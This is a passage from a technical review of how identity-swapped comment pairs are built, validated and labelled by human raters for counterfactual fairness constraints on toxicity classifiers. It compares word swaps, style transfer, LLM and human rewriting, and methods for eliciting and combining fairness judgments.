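Asymmetry does not explain the other 56 missed comments, two thirds of the total. The original classifier may have caught some of them only because it gave higher toxicity scores to any comment that mentioned certain groups. Removing that bias would expose how poorly it recognised the abuse itself. In that case, the remedy is better training on abusive comments, since choosing pairs more carefully would not restore these detections.

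The losses were also uneven across groups. With λ = 5, the share of harmless comments correctly left up varied less between identity terms (the average difference fell from 0.084 to 0.041), but the share of toxic comments correctly caught varied more (the difference rose from 0.082 to 0.112). A very light penalty, λ = 0.05, reduced both differences, to 0.058 and 0.078, and halved the CTF gap on non-toxic comments. An operator who cares about catching abuse against every group might reasonably prefer this setting to those that bring the gap close to zero.

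### How swaps go wrong

All of these figures depend on the pairs being valid, but many pairs are faulty because a swap rule replaces a word regardless of the sentence around it.

Some identity terms have other meanings. Dorner and colleagues found that word replacement had turned "white house" into "black house", a difference irrelevant to fairness. Other swaps make false claims, such as an edited comment that called Obama white. The researchers showed crowdworkers 240 pairs made with the 50-term list and asked whether one comment in each pair was more factually correct than the other. The workers picked one in 27% of the answers. A moderator may well have reason to treat a false claim differently from a true one, so such pairs make poor constraints.

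Dorner and colleagues also found problems with swaps between different kinds of identity. One swap replaced "boys" with "Hindus" in "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" Annotators often did not think that such pairs required equal treatment, because the new version can sound mocking. Word lists do not record that "boys" is a casual form of address and "Hindus" is not.

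Several words in a comment often depend on one another. Replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church" leaves "church" unchanged. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) replaces such words in combination, so that "She is going to church" also yields "He is going to temple", and uses a grammar checker and language models to discard unrealistic results. A grammar checker would not catch the sentence about Obama, however, because it is grammatical.

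Majority groups cause a subtler problem because people seldom name them. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) point out that people say "transgender athletes" but otherwise just "athletes", so "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender people to mind. Three of the researchers rated swapped comments and accepted a swap if it read fluently, no longer referred to the original group, deserved the same label and stayed reasonably close in meaning. They accepted 84.5% of 200 swaps in comments about Islam. In samples of 20 for each of the other topics, they accepted 50% for Judaism, 50% for sexual orientation and 35% for transgender people. The samples of 20 give only rough estimates, but they suggest that a rule that works for one religion can fail for most comments about another group.

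A swap can also hide a bias that affects both identity terms. When Fryer and colleagues replaced Islamic terms with Christian ones, toxicity scores from Perspective, a comment-scoring service, fell by an average of 0.08. When they deleted the terms instead, the scores fell by an average of 0.17. The two averages cover partly different comments because the researchers counted only edits they had accepted, but the difference fits their conjecture that the classifier scores every mention of religion as somewhat toxic. Comparing Islamic terms with Christian ones cannot reveal such a bias, just as the gay/straight pair did not reveal that the blind classifier flagged both sentences.

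### What longer lists mend

The 50-term list lacks many groups, and nearly all of its entries are single words, though people often describe themselves in phrases. In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) built HolisticBias, a larger set of 594 descriptors in 13 categories such as ability, religion and socioeconomic class. Many of the descriptors are phrases, such as "hard of hearing" or "with a limb difference". They began with their own suggestions, added related words from embeddings and a thesaurus-like database, and then asked more than two dozen people, including members of the groups concerned, to correct and extend the list. Combined with nouns and 26 sentence templates, the descriptors yield about 460,000 sentences.

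The longer list revealed faults that the short one could not. For example, a classifier meant to detect offensive messages in chatbot conversations was very likely to flag some simple sentences in which people said they had a limb difference. Templates also avoid several of the failures above. In "I'm a deaf parent", the descriptor can only refer to a person, and the sentence makes no claim about the world that a swap could make false. But template sentences are short and quite unlike real comments. Dorner and colleagues used the words from HolisticBias to edit real comments, but a word list doesn't show whether a word in a comment describes a person or something else, such as a house.

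A longer list can make ambiguity worse because it includes more words with everyday meanings. HolisticBias includes "pan", "ace" and "poly" as terms for sexuality and relationships, and Smith and colleagues found that these confused a chatbot even though the words were common in its training data. They also acknowledge that the list covers only US English and a few nationalities, and leaves out combinations such as "homeless and disabled". *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) reports more than 600 descriptors and 472,000 sentences in the English dataset, and extends it to other languages through translation.

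One way to handle ambiguous identity words is to store their meanings with them. Klu and Sethi (2023), in *TIDE*, compiled 15,123 identity terms for ethnicity, religion, gender and sexuality, and marked those that have a non-identity meaning or a disparaging tone. Marking disparaging terms can keep a neutral word from being swapped for a slur. The marks for non-identity meanings proved harder to use. Klu and Sethi tested ways of finding identity terms in comments that people had already labelled, and scored them by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. Simple matching against the lexicon scored 91.1%. Filters meant to skip uses like "black" as a colour missed more genuine mentions and lowered the score. The filters may still be worth using to build pairs, because a missed mention loses only one possible pair, while a bad pair can force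 errors on every comment connected to it.

### What auditors still use swaps for

HolisticBias remains in wide use, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls it a foundational resource. Auditors still swap identity words mainly because they know exactly what changed between the two inputs. If the outputs differ, they can trace the difference to a particular term, which is much harder after a free rewrite of the sentence.

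Recent audits of generative models rely on such swaps. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes a prompt such as "She decided to work as", replaces "She" with each entry in a list, such as a list of male names, and collects hundreds of continuations. It merges these into a tree of probabilities, so an analyst can compare two lists and find differences that a single answer would rarely show. The analyst writes the prompt and can make sure that every swap fits it, which avoids most of the trouble with "white house".

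The choice of terms is still a weak point. The tool takes its lists from ConceptNet, a public database of related words, or asks a language model to write them. Pelossi and colleagues warn that the second method uses one model's biases to test another's, and let the analyst edit every list before the test.

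## Building pairs by rewriting sentences

Swapping one word turns "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to church". Producing the better "Jews go to temple" by word swaps requires a list that pairs "church" with "temple". A model that rewrites whole sentences doesn't need this list, because it can learn from ordinary text which words go with which group.

In some languages, even changing a person's gender requires rewriting. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 669 gender "twins" of invented freelancer profiles in five languages. English profiles often stay nearly the same, but in French "consultant expérimenté" becomes "consultante expérimentée", and similar changes occur throughout the profile. A French swap list would therefore need both forms of almost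 every adjective.

The drawback is that a model free to change "church" is also free to change words that should have stayed.

### Style transfer

Dorner and colleagues used Civil Comments, a dataset of about two million online comments. Human labellers had recorded which demographic groups some of the comments mention. Style transfer needs only such labels, not examples of correctly rewritten comments.

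Dorner and colleagues first trained a classifier to estimate p(j|s), the probability that comment s mentions group j. Its balanced accuracy was only 65.4% for bisexual people and 54.9%, near chance, for physical disability. They kept only groups for which it exceeded 90%, and also dropped mental illness because their word lists had no counterpart for it, which left 15 groups.

Next they trained a generator from BART, a pretrained language model that can fill gaps in text. They masked the tokens to which the classifier gave above-average attention, put the name of a mentioned group in front, and trained BART to restore the original comment. The generator could thus pick up rare terms that people use for a group in this kind of comment. To rewrite a comment about group j so that it mentions group j′, the method then takes three steps:

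1. Mask the token whose removal lowers p(j|s) the most, and repeat until the probability is below 0.25.
2. Put the name of j′ in front and let the generator propose ways to fill the gaps.
3. Keep the candidate s′ with the largest difference p(j′|s′) − p(j|s′).

Suppose the classifier gives "Christians go to church" a probability of 0.98 for mentioning Christians. Masking "Christians" might lower this only to 0.60, because "church" is still there, and then masking "church" might lower it to 0.10. The generator would then receive "Jewish" and "___ go to ___", and could fill in "Jews" and "temple". But if the first mask had lowered the probability to 0.20, masking would have stopped with "church" in place, and the result might be no better than a swap. A threshold below 0.25 would mask more of these dependent words, but would also remove more of the comment.

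The score in the third step measures only the change of group. Only the unmasked words preserve the rest of the meaning, and they aren't always enough. Dorner and colleagues print five randomly selected examples. In one, a comment called it a canard to describe the United States as a "Christian nation", and the rewrite replaced that phrase with "white racist nation". In another, the writer had cited "Hispanics being rapists and murderers" as fake news. The rewrite changed this to "homosexuals being raped and murderers" and changed the place name "Greenville" to "Green Mountain". The first rewrite adds an insult, so a moderator could reasonably treat the two versions differently.

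### Three ways of prompting GPT-3

Dorner and colleagues also used GPT-3, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2020, in three ways. First, they instructed it to rewrite a sentence to be about j′ rather than j. Second, they gave much the same instruction in its edit mode, which altered a supplied text instead of continuing it. Third, they swapped the identity words and then had the edit mode "fix grammatical errors and logical inconsistencies". The third method could in principle correct "Jews go to church" while leaving most of the sentence unchanged.

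They then filtered out failed transfers with the same group classifier. A pair stayed in if the new text had a probability above 0.5 of mentioning the target group and below 0.5 of mentioning the original one. (The paper's appendix prints the two inequalities the other way round. This must be a slip, since that rule would keep only the failures.)

Dorner and colleagues made 75 attempts per method for each ordered pair of groups, or 15,750 attempts per method if they covered all 15 groups. Judging by the final number of pairs, about 54% of the plain rewrites, 31% of the edit-mode rewrites and 45% of the repaired swaps passed the filter.

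These success rates measure only whether the group changed, so a pair can pass the filter and still be useless. In one of five randomly selected edit-mode examples, a comment that Judaism, Christianity and Islam are all Abrahamic religions became "Hispanic people are all the same." In another, several sentences praising Christianity replaced a string of letters standing for sexual and gender minorities. Both rewrites pass because the filter checks only that the new text mentions the target group and no longer mentions the original one. To satisfy the first pair, a toxicity classifier would have to give the same verdict to a stereotype and a remark about religious history.

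### What the pool contains

The final training pool had 100,000 pairs: 42,500 from word replacement, 42,500 from style transfer and 15,000 from GPT-3. The GPT-3 pairs were 6,200 plain rewrites, 3,500 edit-mode rewrites and 5,300 repaired swaps. These proportions partly reflect cost. Dorner and colleagues could sample from 980,667 word replacement pairs and 681,111 style transfer pairs. They had only 15,356 training pairs from GPT-3 and used nearly all of them.

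To check that rewriting had made the pool more diverse, they trained a classifier to tell word-replacement pairs from the others. It was right more than 91.6% of the time on a balanced test set, where guessing would score 50%. So most rewrites are not simple word swaps.

This is weaker evidence of diversity than it looks. If every rewrite contained the same typing error, a classifier could separate the two kinds of pair almost perfectly, even though the rewrites added nothing useful. The actual rewrites do have such features, including missing opening words and altered place names. The check also compares rewrites only with swaps, not with one another, so it can't show whether the 57,500 edits are of many kinds or all of one kind. A more direct test would be to take a sample and count how many edits change only the identity word, how many also change a word that depends on it, such as "church",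 and how many change something unrelated. The differences between kinds of pair do matter in training, though, because classifiers trained on one kind were less consistent on the others.

### Human rewriting

People can do the rewriting themselves. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) collected 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten texts in a dataset called PANDA. The work took 524 crowdworkers five months. A program first searched books, Wikipedia and existing language datasets for passages likely to mention people, using 785 listed terms and a tool that detects names. Workers then marked words that indicate a person's group and rewrote the passages to give that person a new attribute.

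Gender changes in 70.0% of PANDA's rewrites, race or ethnicity in 14.7% and age in 14.6%. Gender is the most common because English marks it on pronouns, which are very common. The categories do not include religion, sexual orientation or disability, so PANDA was not designed to supply a pair like "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple".

The pairs served mainly to train an automatic rewriter, also built from BART. It takes the word to change, the target attribute and the text as input, and training raises the probability of the human rewrite. Unlike the style transfer generator, which is trained only to restore originals, PANDA's rewriter is trained on tens of thousands of correct rewrites, so it can learn how far a change should spread, including which pronouns refer to the marked person.

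Given "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek", the trained rewriter produced "his friends cheek", while a rule-based tool called AugLy produced "him friends cheek". On a set of human rewrites, the trained rewriter's output was on average 5.2 word edits away from the human version, compared with 7.9 for AugLy and 9.3 for TextFlint, another rule-based tool. The same pool of workers probably wrote both the rewriter's training examples and the reference answers, which would favour it somewhat in this comparison.

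Human rewrites also contain mistakes. In one passage, an eleven-year-old narrator can rival "most boys my age". Asked to make the narrator a young adult, a worker changed the age to eighteen but kept "boys", while the model wrote "twenty" and "most men my age". Workers also disagreed about whether a man called Malcolm needed a new name to become African American. Qian and colleagues report that workers agreed on 95% of tokens, but any sensible rewrite leaves most words unchanged, so this figure is weak evidence of agreement on the words that might need changing.

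The money pays for a large set of examples of a judgment that labels of group mentions don't contain. Once a model has learned from them, further rewrites cost little, and Qian and colleagues ran their model over a 160-gigabyte training corpus. The initial expense makes it hard to add new kinds of group. Dorner and colleagues suggest this is why PANDA stays within categories such as gender, whereas style transfer can turn a comment about women into one about Hindus. That flexibility is only partly an advantage, because annotators often rejected swaps like "boys" for "Hindus".

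Even a flawless rewrite can make a bad constraint pair. Qian and colleagues warn that some definitions of hate speech cover only attacks on minoritised groups, so a hateful text about women may no longer count as hateful once it is rewritten to be about men. They also note that the method creates fictional people, such as King Victor in place of Queen Victoria, which makes it poorly suited to detecting misinformation.

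### Language models as writers

Newer language models can write the test sentences as well as alter them. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a testing framework built on the CrowS-Pairs dataset. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 sentence pairs, each of which states a stereotype about one group and makes the same claim about another. GPT-4o mini reduced each pair to a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group, such as emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men. It then wrote pairs of prompts about the topic that differ only in the group. Each prompt had one of four purposes: a question, a recommendation, a direction or a clarification.

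To decide how many prompts to write, Parziale and colleagues tracked the entropy of the words used so far (a measure of their variety) divided by the number of words. They stopped once three prompts in a row had each raised this ratio by less than 0.02 bits. The median stopping point was 11 or 12 prompts, depending on the type of bias. They chose 12, which gives 1,508 × 12 × 4 = 72,384 pairs.

The formula doesn't seem to fit that result. Twelve different words have an entropy of 3.58 bits, or 0.30 per word, and 24 different words have 4.58 bits, or 0.19 per word. The ratio falls as text is added, even if no word repeats, so the rule taken literally would usually stop at the fourth prompt. The published figures presumably come from a somewhat different calculation. Varying the wording around a group's name also doesn't vary how people refer to the group. All 12 prompts on a topic compare the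 same two groups, so in this respect CAFFE is closer to word replacement than to style transfer.

Two of the researchers reviewed all 1,508 topics and groups by hand and corrected errors, but they reviewed only part of the prompts. One of their own examples pairs a question about how emotional sensitivity affects "the lived experiences of gay men" with the same question about straight men. A good answer to the first might discuss stigma that straight men don't face, so the pair looks like an asymmetric counterfactual, which a review should catch. CAFFE would count a sufficiently different answer as a fairness bug.

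### Checking what the models write

Published checks mostly test whether only the group has changed, and seldom test whether both versions deserve the same output. Their figures are hard to compare.

*HInter* (2025) compares the grammatical structure of each swapped text with that of the original, and it discarded 129 million of 132 million variants on this basis. Some of the discarded texts may have been good, since a natural rewrite can change the grammar. The check would probably accept "Jews go to church", because its structure is identical to the original's.

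Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, measured failures in rewriting tabular records rather than text. They asked a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to change a person's race in medical and criminal justice records and adjust any features that depend on it. In the results, 31.9% of the medical records and 22.8% of the criminal justice records broke a dependency that an algorithm had found in the data. The algorithm assumes linear relationships and no hidden causes, so some of these violations may be the algorithm's errors rather than the model's. The rates are still high enough that such output should be checked before use.

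Human reviewers have rated machine-written text more favorably. In *LIBERTy* (2026), annotators gave generated counterfactuals an average of 4.44 out of 5 for being genuine, meaning that the same person might have written the text if only that attribute had been different. For the freelancer profiles, one researcher read all 669 twins and found three kinds of error: altered technical terms, changes to the gender of someone other than the freelancer, and unintended formatting changes. Jouanneau and colleagues called these errors relatively rare but considered the manual check necessary.

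A second model can also do the checking. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) altered transcripts of customer service calls and had Claude-4-Sonnet verify that the meaning was unchanged. They discarded rewrites that failed and retried up to three times. This method scales well, but it checks only meaning, and some of their edits made an agent more polite or apologetic. A supervisor could accept that the meaning is the same and still think the politer agent deserves a better score.

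Some researchers prevent errors by limiting the words the model can choose. The method in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) has a language model pick the replacement that fits from a supplied list, such as "senior" to replace "young" in "young researcher". Others exclude cases where no rewrite would make sense. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, makes no gender swaps for pregnancy or prostate complaints, and *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) rejects sentences that contain phrases such as "child female employee".

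### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | Compiling a list, then almost nothing per pair | Any group with listed terms | Ignores the rest of the sentence ("Jews go to church") |
| Style transfer | Labelled comments and two trained models, then little per pair | Groups that the classifier recognises, including rare terms for them | Changes the content near the mention ("white racist nation") |
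| Prompted rewriting | At least one model call per pair, plus checking | Potentially any group or language the model handles | Adds, drops or replaces content |
| Human rewriting | Months of paid work, or little per pair once a model has learned from it | Categories chosen in advance, mostly gender in PANDA | Typing errors and inconsistent judgments |

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* still uses only word swaps because its training procedure transforms every response the model produces. Calling a language model each time would be expensive and might introduce demographic changes of its own. The swaps leave fixed phrases such as "White House" unchanged, but they also miss names and indirect cues.

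Rewriting a sentence can fix problems that a word swap creates, but it seems to preserve the content less often. Crowdworkers said the content had survived in 88.1% of answers about word swaps, compared with 79.2% for style transfer and 78.4% for GPT-3. For an operator building pairs from real comments, a reasonable compromise is to swap the identity word first and have a language model repair only what the swap broke. A reviewer can then compare the repaired sentence with the plain swap to see every change the model made.

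## Asking people which pairs should be treated alike

Every way of building pairs produces some bad ones, and a program that checks only whether the group has changed cannot find them. Dorner and colleagues therefore asked people. They showed pairs of comments to US workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked whether it would be unfair for a content moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The workers chose between four answers, which amount to these rules:

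- The moderator must delete both comments or keep both.
- A moderator who deletes comment a must also delete b, but may delete b alone.
- A moderator who deletes b must also delete a, but may delete a alone.
- The moderator may delete either comment alone.

### From four answers to a yes-or-no label

Dorner and colleagues then reduced the answers to a similarity function φ, mapping "delete both or keep both" to φ = 0 ("treat alike") and the other three answers to φ = 1 ("need not be treated alike"). This discards the information about which comment may be deleted alone. Let a be the remark that a film is "so old" and b the version with "gay". A sensible rater would say that a moderator who deletes a must also delete b, but may delete b alone. Mapping that answer to φ = 1 removes the pair from the constraint set, so a classifier can delete the harmless remark and keep the insult without violating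 any constraint.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) keep the direction of each judgment in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*. They asked 43 people to judge pairs of criminal defendants, with nearly the same four options, and turned each answer into inequalities between probabilities. For comments, let p be the probability of removal. "Whoever deletes a must also delete b" becomes p(b) ≥ p(a). "Delete both or keep both" becomes this inequality and its reverse, so p(a) = p(b), and "may delete either alone" adds no constraint. An inequality can also cause fewer errors than an equality. In the earlier example, a single bad pair linked 400 harmless comments to 300 toxic ones and forced 300 errors. If the pair only requires the toxic comment's probability of removal to be at least as high as the harmless one's, a classifier that makes no errors satisfies it.

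The direction matters even more when raters disagree. Suppose two of five raters answer "delete both or keep both", two answer that deleting a requires deleting b, and one would accept any treatment. The pair gets φ = 1 by three votes to two, which removes it from the constraints, although four of the five raters would object to a moderator who deleted a and kept b. Jung and colleagues avoid this by weighting each inequality by the share of raters who want it, here 0.8 for p(b) ≥ p(a) and 0.4 for the reverse. If the classifier removes a with probability 0.5 and b with probability 0.2, the weighted violation is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, while the same gap in the other direction would give 0.12.

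It also matters whether raters give their own view or predict other people's. In their first study, Dorner and colleagues asked workers for their own answer and then for the one they expected from the average American. The totals barely differed. For pairs made by word replacement, workers called unequal treatment unfair in 85.9% of their own answers and 84.9% of their predictions. But each worker gave the two answers one after the other, which may have made them more similar.

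The later studies asked only about the average American. This may reduce the influence of raters' unusual opinions, but Dorner and colleagues did not check these predictions against a representative survey. The question also favours majority opinion, which may be a poor guide for comments about small minorities.

### What nine raters said about each pair

The first study covered 720 pairs, with 240 each from word replacement using the 50-term list, style transfer and GPT-3. A third of the pairs changed gender, a third changed between Christian and Muslim, and a third changed between black and white. Nine workers judged each pair.

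| Method | Unequal treatment unfair (share of answers) | Unequal treatment unfair (share of pairs, by majority) | Group changed as intended (share of answers) | Neither comment more factual (share of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Style transfer | 85.2% | 96.2% | 79.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% | 81.9% | 78.5% |

The majority figures are higher because a pair counts in full once five of its nine raters agree. They still show real disputes over some pairs. If every rater had an independent 85.9% chance of calling unequal treatment unfair, whatever the pair, the majority would call it unfair for 99.6% of pairs. That would leave about one exception in 240 pairs, but word replacement had six.

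Dorner and colleagues also screened the workers. After trouble with bots and careless workers in pilot runs, they admitted only people who gave the intended answer on nine of ten pairs that had a fairly obvious one. Some such test was necessary, but it also excludes people who honestly disagree with the researchers about those pairs, so it may have raised agreement.

Word replacement changed the group as intended more often than the other methods, and its rate of preserving content was about nine points higher. On the fairness question, however, it led style transfer by only 0.7 points and GPT-3 by 2.7. Dorner and colleagues suggest that false claims, such as that Obama is white, offset part of its advantage. The factuality results are consistent with this, but they differ by only 3 to 6 points, so false claims may not be the whole explanation.

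The question itself is another likely reason. Most comments are harmless, and a poor rewrite of a harmless comment is usually harmless too. A rater who thinks neither comment should be deleted can call it unfair to delete one, even if the two have little in common. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of reasoning in interviews with parents and social workers about software that predicts the risk of child abuse. Some participants called a decision unfair because they thought it was wrong for one child, without comparing the two cases.

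Such a pair does little harm in toxicity classification, where keeping both comments is correct anyway, but its label may not apply to another task. One remedy is to ask separate questions, as *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019) does about what defendants deserve and how a decision would help or harm them. A moderation study could ask whether each comment breaks the rules and then whether the difference between them should matter.

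### A similarity function learned from the answers

The training pool was too large for people to judge pair by pair, so Dorner and colleagues trained a model to predict the judgments. They used BERT, a pretrained language model, which processed both comments together and estimated the probability that the pair need not be treated alike. They chose the pairs to label by active learning. In each of six rounds, they asked workers to judge 1,000 pairs on which the model was least certain, then trained it on the answers. They discarded failed queries, which left 5,490 labelled pairs.

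Only one worker had judged each of these pairs, and single judgments proved unreliable in hard cases. Dorner and colleagues picked 500 pairs that both the worker and the model had labelled "treat alike", but for which the model's confidence was low, and asked two more workers about each. For 47% of the pairs, both new workers disagreed with the original one, so the majority vote reversed the label.

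To test the model, they drew a set T of 500 random pairs from the pool and had five raters judge each pair. For 78.8% of the pairs, a majority of its raters said the pair should be treated alike, a far smaller share than in the first study. One probable cause is that the first study only swapped groups of the same kind, such as one religion for another, while the pool also included swaps from gender to religion. The two studies also differed in their word lists, number of raters and questions, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

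In the published results, "positive" means "need not be treated alike", so a true positive is a bad constraint pair that the model correctly classifies. T contains 106 bad pairs and 394 good ones. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, which are averages over ten training runs.

| Probability above which the model flags a pair | Bad pairs caught (of 106) | Good pairs flagged (of 394) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
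|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 18 | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| 0.1 | 37 | 28 | 80.7% | 64.0% |
| 0.01 | 49 | 52 | 78.3% | 66.7% |

Even at its best balanced accuracy, 66.7%, the model missed more than half of the bad pairs, and most of the pairs it flagged were good. Many flagged pairs had "boy" or "man" replaced by an identity term, as in the fishing question where "you boys" became "you Hindus". The model also flagged some GPT-3 rewrites that had nothing to do with the original comment. Both kinds follow a recognisable pattern, so they are easier to learn than an asymmetric counterfactual that depends on one unusual insult.

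### When filtering is worth its cost

Dorner and colleagues used the model with a threshold of 0.5 to filter the training pool, which removed 11.5% of the pairs. They then trained toxicity classifiers with CLP. They found no clear gain on the ordinary pool. Balanced accuracy was 85.9% with and without the filter, and pair consistency on T rose from 96.5% to 97.4%, an increase smaller than the uncertainty over five training runs.

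The table above helps explain this. Applying the filter to T would leave 376 good pairs and 76 bad ones, reducing the share of bad pairs only from 21% to 17%. Dorner and colleagues add that even a perfect filter might help little when most pairs are already valid.

Filtering reduced the average gap between groups in the share of toxic comments caught from 15.7 to 11.1 percentage points, but increased the average gap in the share of harmless comments left up from 6.1 to 10.0. It therefore undid part of the change that CLP training had made to both gaps, though a weaker penalty might have done the same.

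The filter did help with the pool that contained 10,000 plainly wrong random pairs, where it raised balanced accuracy from 71.1% (plus or minus 17.4 points) to 79.3% (plus or minus 2.2). The first interval contains the second, so the clearest benefit is that training results varied much less from run to run. Accuracy was still 6.6 points lower than with the ordinary pool. These wrong pairs were also easy to detect, because two random comments seldom share any wording. The experiment shows that a filter can remove gross errors, but it provides little evidence about subtle ones.

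Dorner and colleagues also tested artificial rules for which pairs are valid. Under one rule, only word-replacement pairs were valid, so 57.5% of the pool was bad. With a heavy CLP penalty (λ = 125), balanced accuracy averaged 73.9% without a filter, 77.2% with a filter that correctly classified three quarters of the good pairs and three quarters of the bad ones, and 86.1% with a perfect filter. Under another rule, pairs were valid if the change stayed within one category, such as religion. Even a perfect filter then raised balanced accuracy only from 78.9% to 80.7%, which is within the uncertainty. They attribute this to some of the remaining pairs being hard to satisfy without losing accuracy. Filtering therefore helps when the bad pairs are what lowers accuracy.

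The labels were cheap. Workers earned $0.83 for eleven questions, one of which only checked their attention, so 5,490 answers cost about $460 before fees and rejected work. Experts would cost far more. An operator can first have people judge a random sample of the pool. A sample of 500 pairs is enough to estimate the share of valid pairs to within about four percentage points. If most pairs are valid and the problems with the rest are mild, the operator can use the sample as a test set and skip the filter. If many pairs join toxic comments to harmless ones, it may be simpler to fix the method that generates them, for instance by no longer exchanging "boys" for "Hindus".

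### Comparisons, small samples and interviews

Yes-or-no answers produce a list of pairs. Recovering a graded distance d takes other questions, and people are not used to giving consistent numerical distances. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, therefore relies mostly on an easier question: is a closer to b or to c? The method picks a reference comment r, uses such comparisons to sort all other comments by their distance from r, and then asks for a few numerical distances along the sorted list. For 1,000 comments, sorting takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, whereas a complete metric would need 499,500 distances. The estimate for any two comments is

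d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

By the triangle inequality, this estimate never exceeds the true distance. An underestimate is safe because it only makes the Lipschitz condition stricter, but it can make the condition much too strict. If a slur and a complaint about parking both lie at distance 0.6 from r, their estimated distance is 0, and the classifier must treat them identically. Ilvento therefore uses several reference points and takes the largest estimate.

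Human judgments can violate the triangle inequality. The panel's did for the comments about Hindu neighbours, where d(a, b) = 0.1, d(b, c) = 0.2 and d(a, c) = 0.9. With a as the reference, the estimated distance between b and c is |0.1 − 0.9| = 0.8, four times the panel's own figure, so the guarantee fails. Dorner and colleagues also warn that the number of comparisons can be impractically large.

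Kim and colleagues ask experts about a small random sample of pairs and provide a guarantee about averages. The operator defines comparison sets, such as all pairs that exchange one religion for another in comments about neighbours. Within each set, the average gap between scores may exceed the average distance by at most τ. If the average distance in a set is 0.02 and τ is 0.03, the average gap is at most 0.05, so no more than a quarter of the pairs can have a gap above 0.2. The guarantee does not apply to individual pairs, so someone whose comment is in a pair with a gap above 0.2 has no grounds for complaint under it.

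The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so an operator can protect many of them. But it is also inversely proportional to the smallest set's share of the sampled pairs. If that share is 1%, the experts must judge about ten times as many pairs as they would at 10%. It is better to sample pairs from rarely mentioned groups more often.

Another approach uses a few pairs known to be similar to predict which other pairs are similar. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks, such as those that link users to one another. It also adds some links at random to reach parts of the network without any labels. That would be risky for comments, since a random link can join a toxic comment to a harmless one.

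When people cannot compare members of two groups directly, *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* ranks the members of each group separately and links those with similar ranks. Applied to comments, this would link the worst remarks about Muslims to the worst about Christians. The method works only if the two groups' comments are about equally severe overall. If most remarks about one group are vicious and most about the other are mild, it links vicious remarks to mild ones.

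None of these methods records why people judge as they do. Cheng and colleagues collected reasons by interviewing 12 people for about 90 minutes each, asking them to think aloud while they compared synthetic child abuse cases. Participants could also set a weight for each feature and see which cases then came out as similar. One participant put a four-year-old ahead of a twelve-year-old because the older child could more easily say what was happening. Unlike a label alone, a reason like this can guide decisions on many other pairs.

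### Disagreement and whose judgment counts

Dorner and colleagues expect actual stakeholders and experts to disagree less than crowdworkers, but the interviews by Cheng and colleagues offer little support for this. The 12 participants were unanimous on only one of 14 fixed pairs of cases, and three pairs had no majority answer. Participants mostly agreed that cases differing only in gender or race should get equal priority. When only the child's age differed, six put the younger child first and five wanted equal priority. But unanimity among 12 people is a demanding standard. If each participant had agreed as often as the crowdworkers did on word replacement, they would have been unanimous on about two of the 14 pairs. The study is also not a strong test of expert opinion, because eight of the participants were social work students, three of whom had no experience as social workers.

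More recent results also show only moderate agreement. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, had ten annotators judge 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when all raters agree, was 0.55 and 0.51, respectively. If raters gave both answers equally often, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two raters agreed on about 78% of pairs.

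Shah then asked how large a difference in risk scores is acceptable between similar defendants, which a yes-or-no similarity label does not capture. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents each judged 200 pairs from their own group. The median limit was 0.035 among Black respondents and 0.060 among white respondents, but the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero. Limits varied more within each panel than between the two medians. The middle half of limits ran from 0.020 to 0.100 among Black respondents and from 0.035 to 0.178 among white respondents. Choosing a panel by race alone would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

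Some disagreements between raters are about facts. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), a survey of 576 people, found that respondents who agreed about a feature's properties reasoned similarly about whether a decision may use it. Two raters may likewise share a principle about insults but disagree about whether readers still take a particular word as an insult. Discussion can settle such cases. Ilvento calls disagreement "a feature, not a bug" because it may expose an error in the data, a difference in expertise or a real lack of consensus. She recommends that raters who strongly disagree discuss the case.

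When raters disagree, the rule for combining their answers can matter more than the answers themselves. In T, 70.9% of individual answers favoured equal treatment. If raters answered independently with that probability on every pair, requiring all five to agree would keep 18% of the pairs, requiring a majority would keep 85%, and requiring only one vote would keep 99.8%. Real raters tend to agree on the clear cases, so the true range is narrower but still wide. Dorner and colleagues mention the one-vote rule as an option for some contexts. It lets a minority of raters flag an unfairness that others miss, but it would also admit most of the bad pairs.

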